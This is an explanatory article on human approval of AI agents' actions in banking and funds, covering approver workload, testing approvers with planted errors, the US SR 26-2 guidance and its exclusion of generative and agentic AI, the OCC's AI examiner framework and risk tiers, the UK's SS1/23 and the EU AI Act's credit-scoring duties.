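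Approvers also need enough time. If the example fund's agent proposes 20 orders a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, approval takes five hours a day. An approver who has 40 minutes can spend two minutes on each order, enough to read the agent's summary but not the filing behind it. It is also hard to stay alert for rare errors. If one order in 100 is seriously wrong, the approver will see one about once a week.

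The fund can measure how well its approver catches faulty proposals. Suppose the reviewer plants 50 of them among the real proposals over several months, with the gate set to block any that the approver lets through. If the approver catches 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be too high. Without such a test, a record of 1,000 approvals and no refusals could mean that the agent makes no mistakes or that the approver isn't checking its proposals.

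Under the OCC's framework, too, a reviewer approving an action needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt it, according to the National Law Review. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the framework's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". The law firm adds that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight worked.

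### The US guidance and its exclusion

For 15 years, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. In its notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew several related documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

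SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance.

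SR 26-2 defines models as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no such theory behind it. A gate that compares an order with 10% of a fund is probably such software. If a bank copied the example fund's design, SR 26-2 might therefore cover neither its language model nor its gate. If the gate adjusted its limits to a statistical forecast of volatility, however, the forecast could count as a model. The exclusion does not affect other rules, such as the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have certain controls.

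Supporters of the exclusion can argue that it is prudent because detailed expectations for a technology that changes every few months would soon be out of date, and banks might spend their effort on documents that no longer fit their systems. The bankers' association complained in 2025 that the old guidance predated recent technology. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible and based on principles. The footnote also tells banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for anything outside the guidance, and the agencies announced plans to ask the public about generative and agentic AI.

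*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that SR 26-2 does not specify what replaces the old expectation. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges them, so the bank needs an answer, though it can choose what that answer is. Another opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have a duty to manage the risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

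Both sides agree that banks remain responsible for these systems, but they disagree on whether banks need a common standard now. The case for flexibility is good for testing methods, since nobody can yet say which tests find the most faults. It is weaker for the choice of reviewer, because the need for a competent, objective person with the power to reject a system does not depend on the technology. The agencies could have kept that one principle for all systems. Instead, the guidance covers a simple regression that predicts defaults but not an LLM that does the same job.

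### The OCC's framework for examiners

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, partly fills the gap. Its title is the current US government term for artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including extensions to model risk management, testing, and internal audit with independent challenge. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

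Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Crowell & Moring reproduce four illustrative tiers:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
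|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts directly, hard to reverse, high impact | Market access, real-time credit decisions |
| High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, with a person monitoring | AI-assisted underwriting |
| Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| Low | No customer or financial data, no direct action | General questions from employees |

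If a bank ran the example fund's agent, the agent would probably be in the top risk tier. A credit assistant is harder to place. One that only summarises documents is a moderate risk, but one whose draft usually becomes the bank's decision looks more like AI-assisted underwriting.

Morrison Foerster report that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for validating these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the system's consequences, its rate of change, the randomness of its outputs and the bank's reliance on third parties. The range, rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how much is at stake. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a system only once may be insufficient under the OCC's framework when updates, prompts or vendors change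 the system's behaviour.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) observes that the OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. It creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A rule that took effect two days earlier also limits the framework's practical force. Under that rule, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for a remedy, only for an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that a departure from the framework is not enough by itself to justify one.

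A bank that reviews its credit agent poorly may therefore hear an examiner's concerns without having to act on them. If the agent's decisions then break lending law, the bank is fully liable, because using AI doesn't change its legal duties. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask before that happens, but it doesn't require a bank to let an independent reviewer stop a system.

### The UK and the European Union

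The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes a broader approach in SS1/23, its principles for managing model risk, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 also defines a model as a quantitative method, but allows its inputs and outputs to be qualitative. A credit memo is a qualitative output, so an LLM that writes one fits this definition more easily than the American one. The PRA asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of the principles to complex deterministic rules that have a material effect on business decisions. A large bank's gate with hundreds of rules might count as complex, unlike the example fund's two comparisons.

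Independent validation is one of the five principles in SS1/23. SS1/23 sets out a supervisor's expectations and carries more weight than the US guidance because it does not similarly promise that departures will go uncriticised. A bank's validators still cannot examine the same undisclosed training data.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers less of finance. It treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless it is used to detect fraud. Loans to companies and share trading are not on the Act's high-risk list, so the example fund's agent is outside this category.

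The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, govern the data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

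A lender that repurposes a general-purpose LLM to score loan applicants becomes the provider itself and takes on the provider's duties, including documenting a model it did not train. The Act helps a little by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to firms that build on their models. The summary may show that the model was trained on news sites and public web pages, but a validator cannot tell from it whether the model has learned to associate a postcode with default.

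Before a credit-scoring system goes on the EU market, its provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. The Act prescribes an internal procedure for this category, with no outside body involved. From December 2027, a lender that has turned an LLM into a credit scorer will therefore be legally required to assess its own system.
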